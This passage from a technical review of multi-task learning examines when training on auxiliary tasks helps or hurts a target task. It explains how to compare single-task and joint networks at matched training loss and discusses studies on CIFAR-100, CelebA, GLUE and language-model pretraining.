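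For language tasks too, the effect of joint training depends on which tasks are combined. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that adding mathematics problems improved coding, while adding coding problems seemed to hold back progress on puzzles.

Apart from the doubtful logic result, most of these effects are a few points in either direction. Supervised fine-tuning on mixed domains can cause larger drops, such as the 4.6 points on science that Zhu and colleagues found. But the studies use different models, data and training lengths, so comparing them doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself reduces interference.

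### Order and direction

Training on domains one after another can reduce accuracy far more than mixing them. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science accuracy fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. In the opposite order, science accuracy reached 40.8%. With three domains, training on science, then mathematics, then logic left the model at 63.8% on logic, even though logic came last. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science worked much better, with 87.3% on logic and 84.0% on mathematics, slightly above the mathematics-only model. *Composition-RL* also got better results from training on mathematics and then physics than from mixing them.

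Weller and colleagues' rule doesn't cover these cases, because Yang, Wang and colleagues used 5,000 problems from every domain. The rule also compares joint training only with sequences that end on the target task, but in the worst result for science, training continued on something else after science, and the model partly lost what it had learned.

*A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) is the largest recent study of the direction of transfer, with 751 fine-tuning runs on models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Earlier comparisons of datasets did not separate the effect of the kind of task from the effect of its subject matter. To separate them, Siboni and Rostami generated eight kinds of exercise from the same 110 neuroscience papers, including definitions, questions that combine several facts, and critiques of a study's methods. In each run, they trained a model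 on 6,000 examples divided equally among some of these kinds, then tested it on a kind it had not trained on.

In the 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average exercise type with definitions raised accuracy on the multi-fact questions by 5.3 points. Adding multi-fact questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Critiques were the most harmful type, lowering accuracy on multi-fact questions by 9.7 points when they replaced an average type. A model trained on all seven other types answered 22% of multi-fact questions correctly, barely more than the 20% it answered correctly without fine-tuning.

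The models never trained on the target task, so these effects aren't transfer in the sense of a difference from a single-task baseline. Adding one type of exercise also left less room for the others. The scoring program compared answers with a reference text, so a model could gain or lose points by learning a different answer style. When Siboni and Rostami counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others disappeared or reversed.

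*Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same dependence on the target task. It fine-tuned a model to write code, translate it between programming languages and summarise it in English. Dropping translation from the mixture raised the score for summarising Python code by 19.7%, while dropping code writing lowered it by 24.9%. For translation, code writing was the essential task to include in the mixture.

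Some developers average the parameters of several models instead of choosing a single data mixture. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) reports both interference and useful transfer when fine-tuning a model on several domains. It describes training specialised models on a common core of data plus extra data for each domain, then averaging their parameters.

### A baseline that has already learned many tasks

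Single-task baselines for these models start with more training than those for the first GLUE networks. The LSTM for RTE had no earlier training on MNLI or any other GLUE task, whereas the mathematics specialist in *To Mix or To Merge* had already been trained on a vast amount of general text and then on 14 million examples of mathematics, science, code, conversation and tool use. Comparing the specialist with the joint model therefore shows only what the other domains add during the last stage of training. If earlier training on those domains had already improved the model's mathematics, the specialist has that benefit too, and the measured transfer may be close to zero even though the tasks have a lot in common.

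Earlier training also makes it hard to tell what a model gains from training on another domain. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that training on logic puzzles alone raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 36.4% to 60.6%, nearly as high as the 66.3% from training on mathematics. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra but remained poor at the games. The puzzles and games probably taught these models little mathematics, and instead made them better at using what they already knew or at presenting answers in the form the checking program expects.

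Differences between domains support this explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the model was trained on them directly. They suggest that the first three are common in pretraining data and the others are rare. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) likewise attributes the unusual behaviour of mathematics and code in mixed training to how much of both subjects its models had already learned. None of these studies varied the pretraining data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

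Even when a model knows a domain well, the effect of training it on another domain can depend on which problems the training data contains. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and then repeated the experiment with mostly hard ones. The harder set raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered it on HumanEval, a test of fairly easy programming problems, from 82.3% to 73.1%. A result for one pair of mathematics and code datasets may therefore not apply to another.

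Starting from a shared pretrained model can become a disadvantage as training continues. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from a multilingual checkpoint and then trained on the same language. The models that started from the checkpoint had a lower loss at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't know why. The same comparison would therefore show positive transfer in a short experiment and negative transfer in a long one.

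## How to compare two runs at the same training loss

Single-task and multi-task networks usually finish at different training losses. To find out which generalises better, researchers have to compare them at checkpoints with the same training loss on the target task. They need a record of both runs from start to finish, because one network usually passes the other's final loss partway through training.

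### The procedure

1. Train both networks with the same encoder and optimiser, tune them equally well, and save checkpoints at regular intervals.
2. At every checkpoint, recompute the target task's own loss on its full training set, with no task weight and with dropout and augmentation off.
3. Measure test performance at the same checkpoints and plot it against that loss, with one curve per run.
4. Compare the curves only at losses that both runs reached.
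5. Repeat everything with several random seeds.

Mueller and colleagues recorded the full training loss and the test performance once per epoch. On an easy task the loss can fall far within the first epoch, so more frequent checkpoints help at the start. They also kept the learning rate constant. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, and test accuracy often jumps when they do, so a checkpoint from the middle of such a run may score worse than a network that finished its schedule at the same loss.

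The logged training loss is a poor substitute for the recomputed loss because each logged value comes from a different batch, and some batches are harder than others. In language-model pretraining, *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that switching batches changed the loss about 50 times as much as a single update did. Averaging the logged losses over an epoch removes much of this noise, but it mixes losses from before and after many updates.

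Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, usually raise the logged loss too. Task weights rescale the loss. If a task has a weight of 0.1 in the joint network's objective, its weighted loss is a tenth of the unweighted loss, which is the one that belongs on the plot.

Recomputing the loss takes one pass through the training set per checkpoint, without gradients, and that pass gives all forty CelebA losses. This can still take too much compute for a large study. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and estimated each one's training loss from 100 random batches. With batches of 32, that is 3,200 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Suppose 1% of the images have a loss of 1 and the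 rest have a loss of almost zero, so that the true average is 0.01. An estimate from 3,200 images then has a standard error of about 0.0017, or 17% of the true average.

Two runs rarely have checkpoints at exactly the same loss, so researchers usually have to interpolate between checkpoints. Suppose a single-task network scores 70% at a loss of 0.2 and 76% at its next checkpoint, where the loss is 0.05. Linear interpolation gives 74% at a loss of 0.1, while interpolating on a logarithmic loss scale gives 73%. That difference is as large as many transfer effects, so these checkpoints are too far apart. The loss may also rise and fall, so that a run passes the same level several times. Using the first crossing is a reasonable rule, as long as the researcher chooses it before looking at the test scores.

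Another approach is to group checkpoints into loss bins. Mueller and colleagues did this when they compared other properties of the networks, such as how sharply the loss rises around a solution. They divided a run's range of training losses into 20 geometrically spaced bins, so that every bin spans the same ratio of losses. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.0001, that ratio is about 1.6. For the early phase of training they used bins 2 to 5, which cover losses from 0.63 to 0.10 in this example. They left out the first bin because the loss is often abnormally high there. For the end of training they used bins 18 to 20 of whichever run had the higher minimum loss, then took the other run's checkpoints from the same loss range.

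The paper plots whole curves for test performance. Its table of transfer values is a separate measurement that averages test performance over the ten checkpoints with the best validation scores, regardless of training loss. Those values therefore measure transfer but not the gap at the same training loss.

Runs with the same training loss can still differ in accuracy from seed to seed. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, fine-tuned BERT on RTE with 25 seeds, using a recipe that trains to almost zero loss. Accuracy on the development set still had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. That set has only 278 examples, so one point is about three answers, and some of the spread is probably luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports image classifiers that averaged 94.42% accuracy, with some seeds above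 95%, but cautions that a high-scoring seed may have been lucky on one test set and be no more accurate on other images.

It is safest to calculate the gap separately for each pair of runs and then average over pairs. Thirty checkpoints from one run don't count as thirty replications, because a network that is unusually good at one checkpoint tends to be unusually good at the next. Mueller and colleagues treated a gap as significant if it exceeded two standard deviations.

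### Splitting transfer into two parts

Let $S(x)$ be the single-task network's test accuracy when its training loss is $x$, and let $M(x)$ be the multi-task network's. The single-task network finishes at a loss of $s$ and the multi-task network at $m$, so transfer is $M(m)-S(s)$. Usually $m$ is higher than $s$, which means that the single-task network passed through $m$ on its way down and $S(m)$ exists. Adding and subtracting $S(m)$ gives

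$$M(m)-S(s)=[S(m)-S(s)]+[M(m)-S(m)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the loss reached, which is the difference between the single-task network's accuracy at loss $m$ and its final accuracy. The second bracket is the gap at matched training loss. The following invented cases show how the two can combine.

| Case | $S(s)$ | $S(m)$ | $M(m)$ | Transfer | Effect of loss reached | Gap at matched loss |
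|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 76 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 76 | 71 | −9 | −4 | −5 |
| C | 80 | 76 | 78 | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| D | 78 | 80 | 80 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| E | 78 | 80 | 79 | +1 | +2 | −1 |

In case A, the joint network has a higher training loss, and it would have no deficit if the single-task network had stopped at that same loss. In case B, the joint network would still be 5 points behind at equal loss. Case C has negative transfer, but the joint network is 2 points ahead at equal loss.

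In cases D and E, the single-task network overfits, falling from 80% to 78% as its loss drops from $m$ to $s$. In case D, stopping the single-task network earlier, without any auxiliary data, would have given the same 2-point gain that the joint network seems to get from the other tasks. In case E, transfer is still positive, although the joint network is worse than the single-task network at the same loss.

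The size of the first bracket depends on how much the single-task network's accuracy changes between the two losses, not on how far apart the losses are. If accuracy is flat between losses of 0.1 and 0.001, the hundredfold difference in training loss accounts for none of the transfer. Training to a low loss doesn't always cause over-fitting. Mosbach and colleagues found that accuracy on RTE did not decline even at a training loss of 0.00001.

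If the joint network finishes at the lower loss, $S(m)$ doesn't exist and the split has to use $M(s)$ instead:

$$M(m)-S(s)=[M(m)-M(s)]+[M(s)-S(s)].$$

Sometimes both versions are possible, and they can disagree. This can happen when both networks trained to a low loss but an earlier checkpoint of the joint network had the best validation score. If the joint network in case C later scored 79% at loss $s$, the first version would give −4 for the loss reached and +2 for the gap, while the second would give −1 for each. Both add up to −2. The joint network is ahead at one loss and behind at the other, so the full curves are more informative than either pair of numbers.

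### Earlier uses of the method

Researchers used comparisons of this kind to study batch size before anyone applied them to multi-task training. Keskar and colleagues compared small and large batches on six networks, including the CIFAR-100 network with the 5.3-point gap, and large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six. Test accuracy did not peak and then decline, so they argued that over-fitting did not cause the gap and that early stopping would not close it.

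Their matching was looser than the procedure above requires. They reported training accuracies, most of them above 99%, but did not match the loss. Two networks that classify nearly every training example correctly can have quite different losses, depending on how confident their predictions are.

Later work changed the interpretation of the gap. *Train longer, generalize better*, which traced it to the number of updates, also introduced Ghost Batch Normalization, which reduces the gap without adding updates. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) then analysed 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, data and training algorithm. They found no evidence that larger batches harm performance on new data, and concluded that differences in tuning and computing budgets explain most of the disagreement between earlier studies.

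A real gap between two runs at the same training loss can still come from something other than the factor under study, such as unequal tuning.

A second group of studies stopped every network at one fixed loss. Jiang and colleagues studied which properties of a network predict how well it generalises. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate. They stopped each network at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 and discarded any that never reached it. When they instead stopped after a fixed number of steps, the networks that learned faster fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone could predict much about generalisation. They preferred to stop at a fixed loss rather than a fixed training error because the error is noisier and is no longer informative once it reaches zero.

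Even in this controlled setting, the training losses varied around 0.01, and networks with slightly lower loss tended to have a smaller train-test gap. The rank correlation was weak (about 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it came from loss differences that most experimenters would ignore. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) used the same threshold but calculated the loss over the entire training set, and also required a training accuracy above 99%.

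A single threshold needs only one checkpoint per network, but it shows the difference at only one point in training. If two curves cross near the threshold, the networks look equivalent there but may differ everywhere else. Mosbach and colleagues came closer to a full plot when they compared development accuracy with final training loss for 450 models fine-tuned on RTE, but these were separate finished runs with different seeds and settings, not successive checkpoints of the same run.

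Matching the loss can reverse a conclusion. *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers* (Dangol, 2026) gives an example from outside deep learning, using simulated networks of adjustable resistors trained under different learning rules. After equal training time, a rule called adjoint coupled learning seemed to generalise better than one called equilibrium propagation, but it was also faster. When Dangol compared the circuits at the point where each one's loss first crossed a fixed level, adjoint coupled learning had the higher test error in 29 of 36 paired runs at a loss of $3\times10^{-6}$, and in 26 of 36 at $3\times10^{-7}$. The median penalty was 6.7% at the first level and 3.5% at the second.

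The reversal was not consistent. The 36 runs used only six circuits, and adjoint coupled learning did better in one of them. With larger circuits of fifty nodes, the method was worse in only 6 of 15 runs. Dangol reports the penalty as an observation about small circuits and doesn't propose a mechanism. A multi-task study that finds a gap with one small encoder has the same reason to repeat the comparison with a larger encoder.

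### Why the split is not causal

The identity holds for any two runs, whatever made them differ. It describes where the difference in accuracy appears but does not identify its cause, so calling the first bracket an "effect" is only shorthand. Joint training changes the loss a network reaches and may also change its accuracy in other ways, so comparing networks at equal loss is not equivalent to an experiment in which only the auxiliary tasks vary.

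In case A, nobody has observed the joint network at a training loss of $s$, so we can't conclude that it would reach 80% there. It might stay at 76% however long it trained. The only way to find out is to lower its loss to $s$, by training for longer or with a different optimiser, and then test it again.

Jiang and colleagues discuss a similar problem with their own measurements. A training setting may improve some property of a network, which then improves generalisation, or it may improve both directly, so that the property predicts generalisation without influencing it. Likewise, the choice of auxiliary tasks may affect generalisation through training loss, or it may affect both directly.

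Networks at the same loss may also have had different amounts of training. A joint network might need 40 epochs to reach a loss that the single-task network reached in 10. This could matter, because *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that language models kept improving on downstream tasks as pretraining continued, even after their pretraining loss had levelled off. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. If something similar happens in multi-task training, part of a positive gap could come from the extra steps. One way to check is to slow the single-task network down, for example with a lower learning rate, so that it reaches the loss after a similar number of steps. This is an imperfect control because it also changes the optimisation.

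### When equal losses are not equivalent

Two networks can have the same average loss but distribute it differently over the training examples. Suppose each has an average loss of 0.1 on 100 examples. The first gives every correct answer a probability of about 90%, so it classifies all the examples correctly. The second gives 98 of the correct answers a probability of almost 100% but gives the other two only 0.7% each, so it gets those two examples wrong, with a loss of about 5 on each.

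*Don't stop me now* (2026) describes earlier work in which the average validation loss rose while accuracy held steady or improved, because a few examples had extremely large losses. Accuracy is also an average, so two networks with equal accuracy may fail on different examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes this point about language models that differ only in their random seed.

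Jiang and colleagues found that networks with the same cross-entropy usually had very similar training errors, which is some reassurance. But these networks were all single-task image classifiers, and most had fitted nearly all of their data. Joint training could plausibly leave a few difficult examples unlearned while fitting the others very closely. Reporting training accuracy and the spread of individual losses alongside the average loss would reveal this.

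The loss also depends on the scale of a network's outputs. In a two-class problem, a network that scores the correct class 2 units above the wrong one gives it a probability of 88%, for a loss of 0.127. Doubling all of its outputs raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss about sevenfold, to 0.018, without changing any classification. This matters most at the low-loss end of the plot, where networks already fit their training data and one may appear to have learned more than another when it has mainly increased its output scale. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses a normalised loss to compare networks trained by gradient descent with randomly sampled ones. A multi-task study could add a similar measure.

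Regularisation also changes what a given training loss means. With strong weight decay, which penalises large parameters, a network may settle at a loss of 0.1, whereas without it the network may pass 0.1 halfway through training. Using the same regularisation settings for both runs only partly solves this, because joint training can itself act as regularisation, as it does in the linear models.

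Data augmentation also makes it harder to compare runs at the same training loss. Jiang and colleagues left it out of their study because many networks trained with it could not reach a training loss of 0.01. Networks trained without it could reach that loss but generally performed worse on new images. If only one of the two runs uses augmentation, the difference in their test performance at the same training loss includes the benefit of augmentation as well as any effect of the auxiliary tasks.

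When some training labels are wrong, a falling loss stops indicating better learning below a certain level. Suppose a yes-or-no task has 10% of its labels flipped at random. A network that has learned the true rule, and gives each correct answer a probability of 90%, has an average training loss of about 0.325. It can get much lower only by memorising individual wrong labels. Two networks at a loss of 0.2 have therefore both memorised some labels, but one may have learned the rule well and memorised a few, while the other learned it poorly and memorised more. The plot can show that their test accuracies differ, but not how much each network learned or memorised.

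### Losses that only one run reached

Two runs can be compared at the same training loss only if both reach that loss. Mueller and colleagues note that a multi-task network typically ends at a loss ten or more times that of the single-task network. If the multi-task network reaches 0.01 and the single-task network reaches 0.0001, the plot doesn't show how they would compare at 0.001. Extending the multi-task network's curve would assume that its accuracy keeps following the same trend. Matching on held-out loss, as in the *ATLAS* comparison of languages, is similarly limited to losses that both models reach.

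The restriction also affects averages over seeds. Mosbach and colleagues found that some fine-tuning runs fail early, when the gradients in the lower layers almost vanish. On RTE, the training loss of these runs stays near 0.69, the loss from guessing between two answers, so they never reach the losses at which successful runs are compared. Suppose 5 of 25 joint runs fail like this and the other 20 match the single-task networks at every loss. The gap at matched loss is zero for those 20, but a fifth of the joint runs failed. The plot can't include the failed runs at low losses, so it needs to show how many runs each point averages.

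## What comparisons at the same training loss have found

The most direct evidence comes from Mueller and colleagues, who plotted test performance against training loss for joint and single-task networks on five sets of tasks. The joint networks generally finished at a higher training loss, but this did not explain the large differences in test performance. On the tasks with the most transfer, the two already differed in test performance at the same training loss early in training.

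### Networks and tuning

| Tasks | Encoder |
|---|---|
| FashionMTL, two clothing tasks | LeNet, a small convolutional network |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ResNet18 |
| CelebA, 40 tasks | ResNet18 |
| Cityscapes, two tasks | ResNet101, pretrained on ImageNet photographs |
| GLUE, eight tasks | RoBERTa-Base, pretrained on text |

Mueller and colleagues searched over nine learning rates, from 0.1 to 0.00001, and six batch sizes. They used the Adam optimiser throughout because it gave better test results than two versions of stochastic gradient descent. The joint networks minimised the plain sum of losses. Both kinds of network trained for the same number of steps, with three seeds.

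The appendix gives the ranges of this search but not the settings it selected. If the joint and single-task networks used different batch sizes, that difference could account for part of a gap between them. Keskar and colleagues found that batch size alone can change test accuracy among networks that fit their training data almost equally well.

### More clothing pictures or shuffled labels

FashionMTL is a test case in which the target task is to sort pictures into ten kinds of clothing and the auxiliary labels are either correct or shuffled. As expected, the correct labels produced positive transfer and the shuffled labels produced negative transfer.

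Both effects were also visible at equal training loss. The gaps appeared when the loss on the target task was still over 1,000 times its final value of about 0.0001, but by then the networks had already learned most of what they would learn about the training labels. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, while a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of 90% for the correct label. The remaining thousandfold fall in loss mostly raises that probability to 99.99%.

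The gain from correct labels is unsurprising because the encoder trained on twice as many pictures of the same kind. It mainly confirms that the plots can detect transfer. The harm from shuffled labels is more interesting, because in Caruana's simulated driving experiment shuffling only removed the benefit of the extra tasks. A likely explanation is that a network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising individual pictures. The features an encoder learns for this may make it easier for the target task's head to memorise too, so that at the same training loss the network has learned less about clothing.

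### Transfer on each task

Mueller and colleagues report the following transfer values for the other four sets of tasks. These values come from each network's best validation checkpoints, not those at equal loss.

| Benchmark | Task | Joint score minus single-task score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (percentage points) | Fruits and vegetables | −8.81 |
| | Outdoor scenes | −5.11 |
| | Large carnivores | −3.39 |
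| | Medium mammals | −2.89 |
| | Fish | +3.49 |
| | Invertebrates | +3.53 |
| | Large herbivores | +3.92 |
| CelebA (0 to 100 scale) | Blurry | −2.73 |
| | Eyeglasses | −1.20 |
| | Grey hair | +4.75 |
| | Double chin | +5.30 |
| GLUE (0 to 1 scale) | STS-B | −0.01 |
| | SST-2 | +0.01 |
| | MRPC | +0.02 |
| | RTE | +0.07 |
| Cityscapes | Segmentation | +0.00099 |
| | Depth error (lower is better) | −0.05 |

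The joint network's depth error was 0.05 lower, so the minus sign in the difference indicates positive transfer. Segmentation hardly changed, so neither Cityscapes task showed negative transfer.

The CIFAR-100 results don't follow any obvious pattern of similarity between tasks. Large carnivores and large herbivores both involve telling big mammals apart, and the joint network trained on the same other photographs in both cases, but one task lost 3.4 points and the other gained 3.9. (The paper's plots call the second task "large omnivores". CIFAR-100 puts omnivores and herbivores in one superclass.)

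The CelebA pattern is easier to explain after the fact. Double chins and grey hair are related to weight and age, which several other attributes also reflect, whereas blurriness is a property of the photograph rather than the face. Four attributes are too few to show that this explanation is more than plausible.

On GLUE, RTE gained 0.07, or 7 percentage points, and the other changes were 1 or 2 points. RTE is the smallest of the eight tasks and also gained in most of the earlier LSTM experiments by Wang and colleagues. STS-B gained 8.3 points on average in those experiments but lost 1 point here. RoBERTa already learned a lot about sentence meaning from pretraining, so it probably has less to gain from the other GLUE tasks.

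The CelebA scores are probably F1 scores multiplied by 100. They can't be accuracies, because the plotted scores for double chin range from about 35 to 55, while random guessing would give 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question and always answering "no" would do far better.

If so, a gain doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 photographs have a double chin. One network labels 20 people as having one and is right about 15, for an accuracy of 96.0% and an F1 of 43. Another labels 50 and is right about 27, for an accuracy of 95.4% and an F1 of 54. The second network's F1 is 11 points higher, even though it makes six more mistakes, because it applies the label more readily. Joint training might improve F1 on rare attributes partly in this way, and a comparison at equal training loss would not rule that out.

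### The curves at equal loss

Mueller and colleagues found that, for the tasks with large transfer, the joint and single-task curves were already more than two standard deviations apart at training losses of about 1 or 0.1, in some cases over a million times the final loss. The plots for MRPC and RTE extend to losses of about 0.0000001, while most of those for CelebA stop near 0.001, perhaps because its training set is much larger and harder to fit completely.

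Whether a given loss counts as early in training depends on the number of classes. With five classes, as on CIFAR-100, assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 1.61, so a network at a loss of 1 has learned something but still has much to learn. Most GLUE tasks and all CelebA tasks have two classes, for which equal probabilities give a loss of 0.69. A loss of 1 on these tasks is worse than guessing, and only the part of their curves below 0.69 shows networks that have learned anything useful.

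The two curves separated well before either network finished, so the joint networks' higher final loss is not the whole explanation for negative transfer. If it were, the curves would overlap until the joint network's stopped, sooner than the other.

Positive transfer is even harder to explain by the training loss each network reached. Over-fitting by the single-task network could put the joint network ahead at the end of training, but it can't create a gap near the start. The transfer values exclude most of the effect of over-fitting anyway, because they use each network's best validation checkpoint. Royer and colleagues' joint networks also did worse on the training images and better on new ones, and the early gaps make over-fitting a less likely explanation for such results.

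These results don't show how much of each transfer value came from the gap at matched loss. For example, Mueller and colleagues did not measure how much of the 8.81-point deficit on fruits and vegetables came from that gap and how much came from the higher final loss. Because the gap appeared early in training, the higher final loss can't explain the whole deficit, but it may have contributed.

Mueller and colleagues' curves support the claim that transfer appears early in training, but not their stronger conclusion that it is determined early. An early gap might persist only because the auxiliary tasks continue to influence the encoder. Training jointly for a few epochs and then on the target task alone would test this. If the gap closed, the early phase would not have determined the outcome.

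Two models can have the same loss but differ in how much they can still improve. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) points out that in a linear model with squared error, the loss depends only on the overall size of the errors, while the next update also depends on how the errors line up with the inputs. Suppose a model has a single weight and two training examples, both with an input of 1. If its errors are +1 and +1, reducing the weight fixes both. If they are +1 and −1, the loss is the same, but the gradient is zero and the model can't improve, because any change that helps one example hurts the other.

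### How far the result extends

Mueller and colleagues concentrated on tasks with significant transfer. Their detailed plots cover seven of the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, eleven of the 40 CelebA attributes and four of the eight GLUE tasks. This selection is reasonable for studying what causes large effects, but it leaves out any task on which a higher final loss cancelled an advantage at equal loss. We therefore can't tell from the study how common gaps at equal loss are, or how often the loss reached is the main factor.

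Selection also makes chance differences a greater concern. Each CIFAR-100 task has 500 test images, so the 2.89-point loss on medium mammals amounts to about 14 images. The two-standard-deviation rule accounts for differences between seeds but not for the choice of test images. Every checkpoint is tested on the same images, so a peculiarity of that test set could affect the whole curve, including its early part. The deficit on fruits and vegetables, about 44 images, is probably too large to explain this way.

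The constant learning rate may have put the joint networks at a disadvantage. It keeps the updates noisy, and in a joint network the other tasks' gradients add more noise. Lowering the rate by the end of training might therefore help a joint network more than a single-task one. If so, gaps measured at a constant rate would overstate the negative transfer under a well-tuned schedule.

Most of the networks were also small, such as ResNet18, with about 11 million parameters, and RoBERTa-Base, with about 125 million. Royer and colleagues found that joint training improved relative to single-task training as networks grew, so the balance between positive and negative transfer might change at larger sizes. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison at the same training loss with much larger networks, or published an independent replication on the same tasks.

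A more basic problem is that networks trained on different data can reach the same training loss in different ways. The joint CIFAR-100 encoder trains on about 20 times as many images, so it may reach a loss of 0.1 on aquatic mammals by using general visual features, whereas a network trained only on aquatic mammals may rely more on memorising them. The extra images alone could therefore produce a positive gap.

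CelebA avoids most of this problem because the joint and single-task networks train on the same photographs, but it still showed gaps in both directions. So the extra labels must be able to change what the encoder learns at a given loss, even without extra images. Despite the uncertainty about F1, CelebA is the study's strongest evidence that the tasks themselves have an effect.

*Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) plots performance against the number of training examples instead of following a single training run. It assumes that these curves are much more regular than curves recorded during training. On CIFAR-100, such a plot could show whether joint training helps as much as adding, say, 500 photographs of aquatic mammals. It would not show whether the benefit came from fitting the training data better or from generalising better at the same loss, so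 it complements comparisons at the same training loss.

### Language models at equal loss

Language models that see each text only once have nearly the same held-out loss if their training losses are equal. Comparisons at equal training loss therefore usually have to look for differences in generalisation on other tasks, such as answering exam questions.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints. They trained models on different text collections and plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data shifted the curves substantially. Changing the architecture had a small effect, and changing the model size or ordinary optimiser settings had almost none.

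The table shows four of their models after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, C4 is more general web text, and MMLU is a set of exam questions. Llama and Mamba are two very different network designs.

| Model | Training text | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
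| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but their average test losses differ by 0.74. MMLU accounts for 0.62 of that difference. The C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. As with transfer, the choice of training data helped some tasks and hurt others.

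This makes gaps between joint and single-task networks less surprising, because joint training always changes the training data, or at least the labels. But these language models were all trained to predict text, and the researchers matched them on a shared measure of held-out loss. The results are therefore only an analogy for Mueller and colleagues' image tasks.

Models can also differ at equal loss when their training data is the same. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a mixture of sources, such as general text, mathematics and code, with either the standard AdamW optimiser or a modified version. Standard training adds up the gradients from several batches at the same parameter values. Nexus updates a temporary copy of the model with a small step after each batch, then gives the total movement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. This favours parameter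 values where the gradients from different batches point in similar directions.

The argument for Nexus starts from a simple case. Suppose each source's loss is a bowl with curvature $a$ and its own lowest point, and these lowest points have variance $\sigma^2$. If a model minimises the average loss over $K$ sources and reaches an expected training loss of $C$, its expected loss on a new source from the same family is

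$$C + \frac{a\sigma^2}{K}.$$

For the same training loss, a model does better on the new source if the lowest points of the sources' losses are closer together. With $a=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the difference between the training loss and the loss on the new source is 0.5 for two sources and 0.02 for fifty. Real losses aren't identical bowls, and a downstream test may not resemble the training sources, so the formula is a reason to try the method but not a way to predict how much it will help.

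For models with 3 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report the following results.

| Measure | AdamW | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss on the pretraining mixture | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on a different text collection | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8k, school mathematics | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| MATH500, harder mathematics | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| HumanEval, programming | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 32.8% | 29.6% |
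| Average accuracy on eight tests | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The 0.004 difference in pretraining loss probably explains very little of the 3.2-point gain. Another optimiser, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.004 would raise accuracy by about 0.3 points. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the pretraining losses were identical to three decimal places, but average accuracy still rose from 21.9% to 23.6%.

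The two mathematics tests account for 2.9 of the 3.2 points gained in accuracy, but loss fell on all eight tests, though by only 0.001 on one of them. Chen and colleagues also tried four strengths of the method on the larger model. All four beat AdamW's average accuracy, even the strongest, which had a higher pretraining loss of 1.622.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that optimiser settings hardly matter therefore doesn't extend to every optimiser. They varied the learning rate, its schedule and weight decay within common ranges. None of these settings directly encourages agreement between data sources, and they acknowledged that a new training method might shift the curves. Both studies can be right, but together they make a gap between joint and single-task networks harder to interpret, because either the data or the path that training takes could cause it.

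*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* provides a more extreme example, using artificial text for which the researchers could calculate the best possible loss. A look-up table of the exact probability of every missing word reaches that loss. But a simple classifier did worse with these probabilities as input than with a trained language model's internal representation. The table predicts the missing words as well as possible without organising the information in a way that is useful for other tasks.

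None of these language studies compares joint and single-task models at the same training loss. Longpre and colleagues came closest. They trained 280 models on one language and 240 on two, but compared them at the same held-out loss. Plotting held-out loss against training loss for languages with little text, such as Swahili, would provide the missing comparison.

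## Whether changing the optimiser removes negative transfer

If interference between task gradients causes negative transfer, a training method that reduces the interference should reduce negative transfer. Specialised multi-task optimisers are based on this idea. Most tests compare them with training on the plain sum of losses, not with single-task networks, so an optimiser can beat that baseline on a task and still do worse than a network trained on that task alone.

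### The case for specialised optimisers

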